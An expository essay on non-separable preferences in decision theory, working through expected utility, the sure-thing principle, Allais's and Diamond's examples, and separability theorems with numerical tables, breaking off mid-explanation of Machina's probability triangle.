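# Non-separable preferences over sets of outcomes and the limits of averaging utility across worlds

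## Outcomes, possible worlds and the expected-utility average

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when the results are uncertain. For each option, you list the possible outcomes, assign each a number for how good it would be, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the products. You then choose the option with the highest total. The number given to each outcome doesn't depend on the other possible outcomes.

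Non-separable preferences do not fit the expected-utility average, because someone who has them cares about how the possible results relate to one another. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, take two examples from economics: a gambler who is more bothered by winning nothing when she could have had a sure prize (Maurice Allais, 1953), and a hospital that would rather draw lots for its only kidney than choose between two patients with equal claims (Peter Diamond, 1967). Some writers call such preferences holistic. There is an old dispute about whether they are irrational or only a problem for the theory, and following it requires a few definitions.

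### States, outcomes and prospects

Suppose a bag holds two red balls, three white and five blue, and someone is about to draw one. The colour of the ball drawn is the **state**, which is one way the world might turn out that the chooser does not control. An **outcome** is what an option yields in one state, here a sum of money. A **prospect** is an option described by its outcomes in all the states, and each row of the table below is a prospect. This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Decision theorists also call a prospect a lottery when the probability of each outcome is given and it does not matter which state produces it.

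| | Red (probability 0.2) | White (0.3) | Blue (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | £2,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Prospect B | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

Preferring B to A here means judging B more desirable. Most philosophers use the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), though many economists mean only that the person would choose B. **Utility** is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome. The usual way to measure it comes from Frank Ramsey and, later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Ruth can have either £1,000 for certain or a gamble that gives her £2,000 if she wins and nothing if she loses, and she is indifferent between them when her chance of winning is 10 in 14. Then £1,000 lies 10/14 of the way up her utility scale from £0 to £2,000, so if £0 has utility 0 and £2,000 has utility 14, £1,000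 has utility 10. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but her preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

The **expected utility** of a prospect is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of prospect f in state s. For Ruth:

- EU(A) = 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.8
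- EU(B) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.0

So she prefers B, even though A pays more on average (£900 against £800).

### Separability

A and B pay the same if the ball is blue, so the blue column adds 5 to both totals and doesn't affect which is larger. If the organiser raises the blue prize to £2,000, the column adds 7 to each, the totals become 9.8 and 10.0, and B still leads by 0.2. With no prize for blue, the totals are 2.8 and 3.0. Ruth's ranking stays the same because it depends only on the states in which the two prospects differ, a condition called **separability**.

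Tom values each additional pound equally but dislikes prospects whose best and worst prizes are far apart. He scores a prospect by its average prize minus a quarter of the gap between its best and worst prizes.

| Blue pays | Ruth's score for A | Ruth's score for B | Tom's score for A | Tom's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 400 | 550 |
| £2,000 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 900 | 800 |

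Tom's preference is non-separable because he switches from B to A when only the column they share changes. B has the narrower gap between its best and worst outcomes when blue pays £1,000, but once blue pays £2,000, both prospects range from nothing to £2,000 and the only difference that matters to Tom is B's lower average. His preference is also a bad one in this exact form. Offered a sure £1,000, he would turn down a free one-in-ten chance of another £1,000 because the extra prize opens up a gap. Other non-separable rules avoid this fault, so Tom's rule is only an illustration here.

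Separability has two standard forms, one for lotteries and one for prospects over states. For lotteries it is the **independence axiom** of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, then for any third lottery C and any probability p, a chance p of B and otherwise C is at least as good as a chance p of A and otherwise C. If we take the blue balls out of the bag, A is a 40% chance of £2,000 and B is a 60% chance of £1,000. Tom prefers B here too, by 350 to 300. Putting the blue balls back mixes both lotteries, half and half, with whatever blue pays. By the independence axiom, no such mixing should change the ranking, but Tom's ranking changes when blue pays £2,000.

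Savage wanted a theory for cases in which the chooser is given no probabilities, so he stated his version, the **sure-thing principle**, in terms of states instead. Suppose two prospects give the same outcome in every state outside some event E (an event is a set of states, such as "red or white"). Changing those shared outcomes must not change how the two prospects are ranked, as long as the prospects still match in every state outside E. This generalizes the blue-column test.

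*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) states the principle differently, in terms of events: if one option is at least as good as another given that E occurs, and at least as good given that E does not occur, it is at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather cycle than take the train whether it rains or stays dry should cycle without waiting for the forecast.

The two wordings are close but don't mean the same thing. In *Separability*, the philosopher Paul Weirich (2015) defines separability for the parts of any whole, such as a shopping basket or a sandwich. One could require that the ranking of a part stay constant however the other parts are fixed, or that the ranking of the part by itself agree with the ranking of the wholes. In Weirich's example, less pepper may be better than more when tasted alone, yet two dashes may be better than one on both a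 carrot salad and a beet salad. The ranking is then constant across salads but disagrees with the ranking of pepper on its own. For prospects, the difference disappears if "better given rain" means "better, holding fixed what happens when it is dry".

Separability can fail because a choice changes the probabilities of the states, even when relations among outcomes play no part. Suppose a smoker who enjoys smoking sorts the possible states by how long she will live. For any given lifespan she would rather have smoked, but comparing her options this way ignores how smoking changes the probability of each lifespan. The sure-thing principle is plausible only where the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Savage's solution, which is to describe the states by something smoking does not influence, such as how her body is disposed to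 react to it. The balls in the bag meet this condition, since picking A or B does not alter which ball comes out.

### Curved utility is a different thing

On the original table, Ruth and Tom both turn down the prospect with the higher average prize, and both would take £1,000 for certain over a coin toss for £2,000. Economists would call each of them risk averse. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) starts from the definition of risk aversion as preferring a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its average.

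The reasons are different, though. Ruth's first £1,000 is worth 10 to her and her second only 4, so her utility curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as her money increases. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, give the usual intuition: a person takes one billion dollars for sure over an even chance of two billion because the first billion buys much more of what matters than the second. The utility of one outcome still doesn't depend on the others, since £2,000 is worth 14 to Ruth whatever else might have come out of the bag. Concavity changes the utilities that go into the average, but they are still averaged in the same way.

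No utility curve can accommodate Tom as well, so long as sums of money are the only outcomes on the list. Let u(£0) = 0. The blue terms cancel in both of his choices. To prefer B when blue pays £1,000, Tom therefore needs 0.3 × u(£1,000) to be larger than 0.2 × u(£2,000), but to prefer A when blue pays £2,000, he needs 0.3 × u(£1,000) to be smaller than 0.2 × u(£2,000).

The dispute over what the utility curve measures is separate from the dispute over separability, though the two are easily confused. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who refuses to swap his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he must be risk averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be indifferent to risk and has no use for a second or third copy. The objection is that von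 Neumann and Morgenstern's method represents his lack of interest in spare copies and another person's dislike of gambling by the same bend in the curve. A common reply is that the curve only has to represent choices, not explain them. Stefánsson and Bradley find this unsatisfying because people use the theory to explain choices and to recommend policies.

Alaoui and Penta answer that expected utility theory can represent both attitudes. They imagine a second good, a yardstick, that a person can trade against money without risk. These trades determine a function f(m), the value of m pounds in units of the yardstick. They then assume that holding more or less of the yardstick never changes how the person ranks gambles over money. From this assumption and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they prove that her utility function must have the form u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is either a straight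 line or an exponential curve, g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α. The number α measures her attitude to risk as such. Two people who value money identically can therefore accept different gambles if their α differs.

The result depends on the yardstick assumption, which is strong, but it clarifies the issue. A utility function can represent some dislike of risk, but it cannot represent any concern that makes the value of one outcome depend on the others. We can detect such a concern by changing the outcome that the options share in one world and checking whether their ranking changes.

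### Three settings in which outcomes can be related

So far only one ball ever comes out of the bag. The same table can describe other situations, and the sums are the same in each, but their meaning differs.

In the bag example, red, white and blue stand for three possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, exactly one of which will turn out to be actual. Averaging across worlds means weighting the utility of each world by its probability, and most of what goes into the average will never exist. The economist Paul Samuelson thought the fact that only one world is actual settled the matter in favour of separability. A coin that lands heads does not land tails, so he asked why what would have happened on tails should "contaminate" a choice about heads. Bradley and Stefánsson quote him alongside the philosopher John Broome, who asks how something that never happens could affect the value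 of something that does. People who feel regret, or who care whether a loser had a fair chance, think the value of what happens can depend on what might have happened instead.

The colours can also stand for groups of people in a town. Policy A gives £2,000 to a fifth of the residents, nothing to three tenths and £1,000 to the other half. Policy B pays the amounts in the second row. Neither policy involves chance. If every resident had Ruth's utilities, the averages would still be 7.8 and 8.0, but the weights would be shares of the population, and the averages would be taken across people within one world. One could then rank worlds by their averages. Separability becomes the claim that residents whom both policies treat alike do not affect which policy is better. Tom's dislike of gaps becomes a dislike of inequality, and Samuelson's argument does not rebut it, since the people with £2,000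 and the people with nothing live in the same town at the same time.

Averaging utility across people also raises a problem that averaging over one person's prospects does not. Ramsey's method fixes each person's utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who are both indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Their preferences match exactly, but one may love Cardiff while the other merely finds it the least bad option. Their choices among gambles don't determine how to add one person's utility to the other's, so a total or average across people needs a further assumption about how to compare them.

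The remaining setting is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which began with the physicist Hugh Everett. On this interpretation, a measurement with several possible results has all of them, each in its own branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, its squared amplitude, which plays the role of probability. If a quantum device with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 replaces the bag, choosing A means that one future Ruth gets £2,000, another gets nothing and another gets £1,000. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) describes a five-dollar bet on the spin of a particle in which the bettor has to weigh his gain in some branches against his loss in others. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, a person should care about all her futures to some degree, and the weights measure how much she should care about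 each. Araújo (2018), in *Probability in two deterministic universes*, describes a more literal version, in which agents live in a computer simulation and the weights are whole numbers that count how many copies of the simulation run with each outcome.

In this third sense, "averaging across worlds" means averaging over things that all exist, so it resembles the town more than the bag, except that the residents are all successors of one person. Whether the rules for choosing under uncertainty carry over is disputed. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, objects to the analogy, and *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) reports one of his reasons, that the branching structure is "a new locus for possible preferences". For example, a person might want at least one of her successors to flourish, or none of them to fall far behind the rest. Samuelson's reply is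 not available here either, because it relies on heads and tails not both coming up, and in a branching universe they do.

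## What judgments about particular cases show

Much of the argument against separability comes from examples. A writer describes a choice, and many readers find a certain answer reasonable, but nobody who maximises expected utility could give it. The most influential examples come from Allais and Diamond. They conflict with expected utility theory in different ways, and its defenders answered them differently.

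### Allais's lotteries

An organiser is about to draw one of 100 numbered tickets. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, you choose between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4 for a separate draw.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would rather have £2,400 for certain than risk getting nothing for a chance at another £100. Many of them also prefer L3 to L4, because both will probably pay nothing and L3 has the larger prize. The average prize is £9 higher in L1 than in L2 (£2,409 against £2,400), and £9 higher in L3 than in L4 (£825 against £816). So people with both preferences give up £9 on average to avoid L1 but won't do so to avoid L3.

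No assignment of utilities produces both preferences. Every ticket has probability 1/100, so we can count tickets instead of writing out probabilities. Preferring L2 to L1 requires

100 × u(£2,400) > u(£0) + 33 × u(£2,500) + 66 × u(£2,400),

and taking 66 × u(£2,400) from both sides leaves

34 × u(£2,400) > u(£0) + 33 × u(£2,500).

Preferring L3 to L4 requires

67 × u(£0) + 33 × u(£2,500) > 34 × u(£2,400) + 66 × u(£0),

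and taking 66 × u(£0) from both sides leaves

u(£0) + 33 × u(£2,500) > 34 × u(£2,400),

which is the opposite of what the other preference needs. A horror of ending up with nothing doesn't help, because lowering u(£0) counts against L1 and L3 equally.

The table shows the conflict with separability. Tickets 35–100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4. If you cover that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 is identical to L4.

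One explanation of the preferences is regret. If you choose L1 and ticket 1 comes up, you know you could have had £2,400. If you choose L3 and win nothing, you would almost certainly have won nothing with L4 either, because L4 would have paid on only one of L3's 67 losing tickets. Another explanation is that people value certainty, which only L2 offers. The philosopher Lara Buchak appeals to attitudes to risk instead. Choosing L1 over L2 raises the chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1 in 100, while choosing L3 over L4 raises it from 66 to 67 in 100, and a cautious person may mind the first increase more.

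Rearranging the tickets helps tell these explanations apart. Suppose L3 pays its £2,500 on tickets 35–67 instead, while L4 stays the same. The probabilities don't change, so someone who cares about certainty or overall risk has no reason to change her mind. But L4 now pays on 34 of the 67 tickets on which L3 pays nothing, so someone who fears regret has much more to worry about if she picks L3.

Certainty can't be the whole explanation either. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, recovers a forgotten example that the French engineer Morlat presented in 1952:

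| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| M2 | 2% | 48% | 0% | 50% |
| M3 | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| M4 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Morlat reported that many people he thought reasonable preferred M1 to M2 but M4 to M3. The two choices differ only in that a 48% chance of 1,000 francs, shared by both options, becomes a 48% chance of the guillotine. The example has the same structure as Allais's, but none of the four options is safe. Morlat thought people go for the million because a 49% and a 50% risk of death seem very similar. But some people may treat M1 as nearly safe, since its risk of death is only 1%, so the example doesn't rule out a weaker version of the certainty explanation.

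### Diamond's kidney

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than give the kidney to either patient outright. This case is a concrete version of a problem that Diamond raised for utilitarian theories of social choice in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967).

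Let u(Ann) and u(Bob) be the hospital's utilities for Ann and Bob, respectively, receiving the kidney. The expected utility of the toss is ½ × u(Ann) + ½ × u(Bob). The hospital can prefer the toss to both outright gifts only if this average is larger than both u(Ann) and u(Bob), which is impossible. If u(Ann) is 10 and u(Bob) is 8, the toss is worth 9, and if both are 10, it is worth 10. The same reasoning works for a biased coin, whose expected utility is a weighted average of the two.

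We can also derive the conflict from the sure-thing principle without using any numbers.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann | Bob |
| Ann outright | Ann | Ann |
| Bob outright | Bob | Bob |
| Reversed toss | Bob | Ann |

The toss and the gift to Ann both give Ann the kidney on heads. Suppose heads gives it to Bob instead. The toss then becomes the gift to Bob, and the gift to Ann becomes the reversed toss. Since the hospital prefers the toss over the gift to Ann, the sure-thing principle requires it to prefer the gift to Bob over the reversed toss. But the hospital thinks any fair toss is better than an outright gift.

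The economist Mark Machina moved the problem into a family. In the example from Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. If each outcome has utility 10, then every coin, however biased, has expected utility 10. The mother should therefore be indifferent between a fair coin, a coin that favours Abigail nine times in ten, and simply handing Abigail the treat. (What she should do once the coin has landed is a separate problem about sequences of choices.)

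Most explanations of these preferences appeal to fairness, but people mean different things by it. Bradley and Stefánsson think the important fact is the counterfactual one that Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. Another explanation is that the hospital owes the two patients equal respect for their equal claims, and picking Ann without a coin toss treats Bob's claim as weaker. These explanations can conflict. Suppose the hospital gives the kidney to whoever arrived first, and Ann arrived an hour before Bob because of the traffic. If all that matters is that Bob could easily have got it, luck with the traffic may be as good as a coin. If respect matters, the answer depends on whether "first come, first served" is an acceptable way to treat people with equal claims. A less flattering explanation is that the coin spares the staff from choosing, in which case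 the preference is about their comfort rather than the patients.

### How the two patterns differ

Both patterns violate the independence axiom. For Allais's lotteries, let Q be a gamble that pays £2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. L1 is a 34% chance of Q and a 66% chance of £2,400. L2 is the same, with a sure £2,400 in place of Q. L3 and L4 are L1 and L2 with the 66% chance of £2,400 replaced by a 66% chance of nothing. By the independence axiom, your ranking of Q and £2,400 should determine both choices. The Allais pattern violates the axiom because the ranking reverses when the outcome of the other 66% changes.

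Someone with these preferences can still hold that no gamble is better than its best prize. The hospital can't hold this if the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", because it ranks a coin toss between them above both. The independence axiom rules this out directly. Suppose giving the kidney to Ann is at least as good as giving it to Bob. Then, by the axiom, replacing Bob with Ann in the toss gives a gamble at least as good as the original. Ann is certain to get the kidney in the new gamble, so giving it to her is at least as good as the toss.

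A theory can allow Allais's preferences without allowing Diamond's. In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble can never exceed that of its best prize, which rules out the hospital's preference. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this a limitation because they think that, in both cases, what could have happened affects the value of what does happen. Their objection is good if people prefer L2 to L1 because they fear regret. If people are just cautious, the two preferences may have nothing in common except the axiom they violate, and there is less reason to want one theory for both.

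### Allais's defence and Savage's change of mind

Economists now usually treat Allais's lotteries as evidence about how people choose, but according to Mongin, Allais meant them as an argument about how a rational person may choose. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, most defenders of expected utility had already conceded that real people don't follow the theory. Samuelson said so outright and defended the theory only as a standard of rationality.

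Allais thought rationality under risk required much less. He required that your preferences form a consistent ranking, that you use objective probabilities where they exist, and that you count one lottery as at least as good as another if it gives you at least as high a chance of reaching every level of prize. Preferring L2 to L1 and L3 to L4 meets all these conditions.

He also gave reasons for having such preferences. A very prudent person may want a guaranteed gain when one is available, but choose the larger average gain when both options are uncertain. More generally, he argued that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. In L2, the 34 tickets that pay £2,400 complete a guarantee, because the other 66 also pay £2,400. In L4, the same 34 tickets give only about a one-in-three chance of winning anything. If the value of a group of tickets depends on what the rest pay, it makes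 no sense to cover up the last column before choosing.

Savage's reaction became part of the debate. Over lunch at the conference, Allais asked him to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked him to choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage picked the certain $500,000 in the first case and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second, and this pair of choices violated his own theory.

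He later changed his mind. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs how. Savage imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. On tickets 12–100, the options in each pair paid the same, so he decided those tickets didn't matter. On tickets 1–11, both choices came down to whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the gift, so he switched to the 11% chance of $500,000. He said he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his original answer.

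Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't explain in either example why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken. A difference of $93.85 looks small next to the price of a car and larger on its own. Similarly, a 1% chance looks small when you compare 90% with 89%, and larger when you compare 1% with nothing. Savage could also have removed the inconsistency by keeping his second choice and giving up the sure $500,000 in the first.

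I think the more serious difficulty is that Savage assumes separability when he sets aside tickets 12–100. Allais would agree that those tickets pay the same within each pair, but would say they still matter because they determine whether $500,000 is guaranteed. Someone who finds separability compelling can use Savage's reasoning to bring his preferences into line with it, but the reasoning gives Allais no independent reason to do the same.

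Mongin also credits the economist Ole Hagen with a technical objection. Allais gave only probabilities, and Savage chose how to assign them to tickets. If the 10% chance of $2,500,000 falls on tickets 91–100 instead of 2–11, the two choices no longer look the same after we remove the tickets on which the options agree. So the sure-thing principle alone doesn't rule out Allais's preferences as he stated them. But this doesn't help someone who thinks only the probabilities matter. She must be indifferent between the rearranged gamble and the original, so Savage's argument still applies to her.

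### Harsanyi's reply to Diamond

Allais's defence doesn't extend to the mother with one treat, so Diamond's preference for the toss needs a different one. The mother ranks the two outcomes equally, so the toss and the outright gift both give her an outcome of that rank for certain. Allais's condition about prize levels would then make the two options equally good.

Diamond defended his position by arguing that the sure-thing principle may be right for individuals but not for society. The economist Amartya Sen took the same view. Harsanyi (1974), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, rejected this exception. In his view, society has to be at least as rational as its members. He held that social welfare is the average of individual utilities, and his argument for this requires social choices to obey the same axioms as individual ones.

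This reply assumes that the hospital's preference is irrational, which is the point in dispute. The hospital can be unfair by picking Ann or Bob outright, because they are different people and each has a claim, whereas a person choosing between prizes for herself can't be unfair to anyone. So Diamond can agree that society should be fully rational and still say that it has a reason to toss a coin, which the individual does not have.

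Harsanyi also argued that giving moral value to artificial lotteries leads to policies that few people would accept. Suppose Ann would live 12 more years with the kidney and Bob 10. Tossing a coin gives 11 years on average, one year less than giving it to Ann, and some people would accept that for the sake of fairness. If Ann would live 30 more years and Bob 10, the toss loses 10 years on average, and far fewer people would want it. I don't think this refutes Diamond. It shows that fairness can't justify losing any number of years, but a hospital can accept that limit and still value a fair chance.

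Another argument for Harsanyi's position uses an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. The observer's chance of getting the kidney is ½ if the hospital gives it to Ann outright, and also ½ (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) if the hospital tosses a coin, so she has no reason to prefer the toss. But if Ann gets the kidney outright, Bob has no chance, and the observer's imaginary half chance doesn't help him. The thought experiment leaves out how the chances are divided between the patients, which was Diamond's concern.

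### What an intuition can establish

Savage told the Paris conference that his axioms were principles "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". A counterexample to that claim would be a thoughtful person who understands the axioms, sees that her preferences contradict them, and keeps those preferences anyway. So it matters whether an intuition survives reflection. Savage gave up his intuition on reflection but Allais kept his, and one person's change of mind is weak evidence about what others would conclude.

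It is much harder to show that people who obey expected utility theory are making a mistake. Mongin separates the weak conclusion that a rational person may violate the theory from the strong conclusion that some rational people must. He thinks Allais's reasons by themselves support only the weak one, because consistency neither requires nor forbids giving special weight to certainty. The strong conclusion would require someone who endorses a general rule of conduct that permits only the Allais choices. A very prudent person might hold such a rule. It would then be irrational for her to choose as Savage recommends, but it would not follow that Savage should change his mind again.

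Defenders of the axioms rely on intuitions too, though they sometimes dismiss these ones as facts about psychology. Savage supported the sure-thing principle partly by saying that hardly any other principle of decision found such ready acceptance. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that the case for Savage's axioms depends on empirical assumptions that later research refuted, so evidence that people violate the axioms is relevant to whether they should follow them. The majority can still be wrong, because a judgment about a case can come from a misleading comparison, as Savage thought his had. A principle can also seem obvious only because nobody has thought of the awkward cases.

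Even if an intuition is stable, we can't infer from it which assumption to give up. When Allais's lotteries are stated with probabilities alone, the contradiction depends on treating a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities, and someone could reject that equivalence instead of the independence axiom. The derivations also assume that getting nothing is the same outcome in L1 as in L3, and that "Ann gets the kidney" is the same outcome with or without a toss. Broome denies both, and if he is right, people can have these preferences without violating separability.

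## What the theorems on separability prove

Separability is a condition on how someone ranks prospects, whereas expected utility is a formula that assigns numbers to them. Several theorems, most of them from the 1940s to the 1960s, connect the two. They show what else a person with separable preferences has to accept, but not whether anyone ought to have such preferences. What she has to accept depends on how many states there are, whether money is worth the same in all of them, and whether separability holds across people as well as states.

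### From separability to a sum

Economists first studied separability in baskets of goods. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace it to work by Sono, Leontief and Samuelson in the 1940s on when the value of a basket is the sum of the values of the goods in it. The mathematics is the same if we replace apples, pears and bread with payments on red, white and blue.

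Gérard Debreu proved the general result in a paper of 1960. Suppose someone ranks all prospects consistently, small changes in the prizes never make her ranking jump, and at least three states matter to her. Then she satisfies the sure-thing principle exactly when her ranking follows a total

V(f) = V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ),

where fᵢ is the outcome of prospect f in state i, and each state has its own function for valuing outcomes. Such a total is an **additive representation**. It's easy to see that a sum implies separability, because the terms for shared outcomes cancel, as the blue column did for Ruth. The converse is much harder to prove.

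The requirement of three states is easy to overlook. With only two, the sure-thing principle requires only that someone's ranking of the prizes in one state not depend on the prize in the other. Even Tom, who dislikes gaps, meets this condition. His score for a coin toss is three quarters of the smaller prize plus a quarter of the larger one, so he meets it because raising either prize always improves the prospect.

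| Heads | Tails | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £600 | 150 |
| £300 | £100 | 150 |
| £300 | £300 | 300 |
| £200 | £600 | 300 |
| £0 | £300 | 75 |
| £200 | £100 | 125 |

No sum of a function H for heads and a function T for tails can match these scores. The tie at 150 would require H(0) + T(600) = H(300) + T(100), and the tie at 300 would require H(300) + T(300) = H(200) + T(600). Adding these equations and cancelling leaves H(0) + T(300) = H(200) + T(100). Tom would then have to be indifferent between the last two prospects in the table, but he prefers £200 on heads and £100 on tails.

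To see what a third state adds, suppose the coin can also land on its edge. Kim shares Tom's two ties whatever the edge pays, but her ranking is separable over all three states. Choose edge prizes z and z′ so that raising the edge prize from z to z′ exactly makes up for cutting the tails prize from £600 to £100. With the prizes in the order heads, tails, edge:

- (0, 100, z′) ties with (0, 600, z) because of how we chose z′, and (0, 600, z) ties with (300, 100, z) because Kim shares Tom's tie at 150.
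- Raising the edge prize from z to z′ therefore also makes up for cutting the heads prize from £300 to £0. By separability, this still holds when tails pays £300, so (0, 300, z′) ties with (300, 300, z).
- (300, 300, z) ties with (200, 600, z) because Kim shares Tom's tie at 300, and (200, 600, z) ties with (200, 100, z′), again because of how we chose z′.

So Kim is indifferent between (0, 300, z′) and (200, 100, z′), as a sum requires. With only two states, we could assume this last indifference, an assumption called the Thomsen condition. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* gives the general rule that getting a sum from separability alone requires at least three components that can be adjusted to offset changes elsewhere. If we add the Thomsen condition, two are enough.

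In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that we can also assume much less separability than Debreu did. If two overlapping groups of states, such as "red or white" and "white or blue", are each separable, then under mild conditions the states they share and the two groups combined are also separable. Someone who accepts separability for a few overlapping groups may therefore be committed to accepting it for all groups.

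Debreu's theorem requires a wide range of prospects. Wakker discusses restricted sets of prospects on which the usual conditions hold but no additive representation exists, because the values would have to become infinite at the best and worst prospects. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the hospital's choice. When the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", nobody can improve a prize slightly to offset a loss elsewhere. But showing that Diamond's preference conflicts with the sure-thing principle doesn't require a theorem of this kind.

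### Why a sum is not yet an average

Consider Joan, who may fall ill next year, stay well, or move abroad. If she falls ill, her first £1,000 pays for treatment and further money does little for her. If she stays well, each £1,000 pays for another holiday. Her values for money in these two states, with £0 worth nothing in either, are:

| | £1,000 | £2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 6 | 7 |
| Well | 4 | 8 |

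Joan adds up values across states, so her preferences are separable. She prefers a £1,000 bet on illness to a £1,000 bet on health (values of 6 and 4), but when the prize is £2,000 she prefers the bet on health (8 against 7). In the expected-utility average, each state's value is its probability multiplied by a utility function shared by all states. Joan's choice at £1,000 would then mean that illness is more probable than health, and her choice at £2,000 would mean the opposite.

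We could give Joan a separate utility function for each state, but then we could no longer infer the probabilities from her preferences. The value of 6 could be a probability of 0.1 times a utility of 60, or a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 12. Both give the same sum, so her ranking of prospects fits both equally well.

Savage's theorem of 1954 is older than Debreu's and derives the average differently. Besides the sure-thing principle, Savage required that a person rank outcomes the same way in every state that matters to her, and that the size of the prize never affect which event she would rather bet on. Joan meets the ranking requirement, since she always prefers more money, but not the betting requirement. Given these axioms and some technical ones about having enough states, a person's bets determine a probability for each event, and her other choices then determine a single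 utility function.

Fishburn and Wakker give a shorter argument for cases where the probabilities are known. Go back to the bag with two red balls, three white and five blue, and treat each ball as a state. Suppose that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, so swapping the prizes on two balls makes no difference. All ten balls must then have the same value function v, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking. The total for a prospect is

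2 × v(red prize) + 3 × v(white prize) + 5 × v(blue prize),

and if we let u = 10v, this becomes 0.2 × u(red prize) + 0.3 × u(white prize) + 0.5 × u(blue prize), which is the expected utility. The assumption about swapping prizes is a substantial one. Someone who fears regret cares which tickets win under each option, as in the rearranged version of Allais's lotteries, and she can reject it.

### Lotteries and the triangle

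Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves that anyone who ranks all lotteries consistently, whose ranking has no jumps, and who satisfies the independence axiom ranks lotteries by their average, or expected, utility. Ruth is indifferent between £1,000 and a 10-in-14 chance of £2,000. By independence, we can replace £1,000 with that chance in any lottery without making the lottery better or worse for her. Prospect B, an 80% chance of £1,000, becomes a 57.1% chance of £2,000 (0.8 × 10/14). Prospect A, with a 20% chance of £2,000 and a 50% chance of £1,000, becomes a 55.7% chance of £2,000 (0.2 + 0.5 × 10/14). Every lottery over these prizes is equivalent to some chance of £2,000, and that chance is Ruth's expected utility divided by 14.

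Value is therefore linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from £1,000 to £0 lowers the value of Ruth's gamble by the same amount whether her chance of getting nothing started at 0% or 90%. Anyone who thinks the move from 0% to 1% matters more than the move from 90% to 91% has to give up independence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom, but their construction assumed it, as Edmond Malinvaud pointed out in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker explain that the construction applies probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if replacing a lottery inside a larger gamble with an equally good one leaves the larger gamble equally good. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published explicit versions of the axiom in 1950.

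Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses a diagram to show what linearity means. Take three prizes, here £0, £1,000 and £2,000, and draw a triangle in which the horizontal position of a lottery is its probability of £0 and the vertical position is its probability of £2,000. The remaining probability belongs to £1,000. A sure £1,000 sits at the bottom left corner, a sure £0 at the bottom right and a sure £2,000 at the top. Ruth's expected utility at any point is

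10 − 10 × P(£0) + 4 × P(£2,000).

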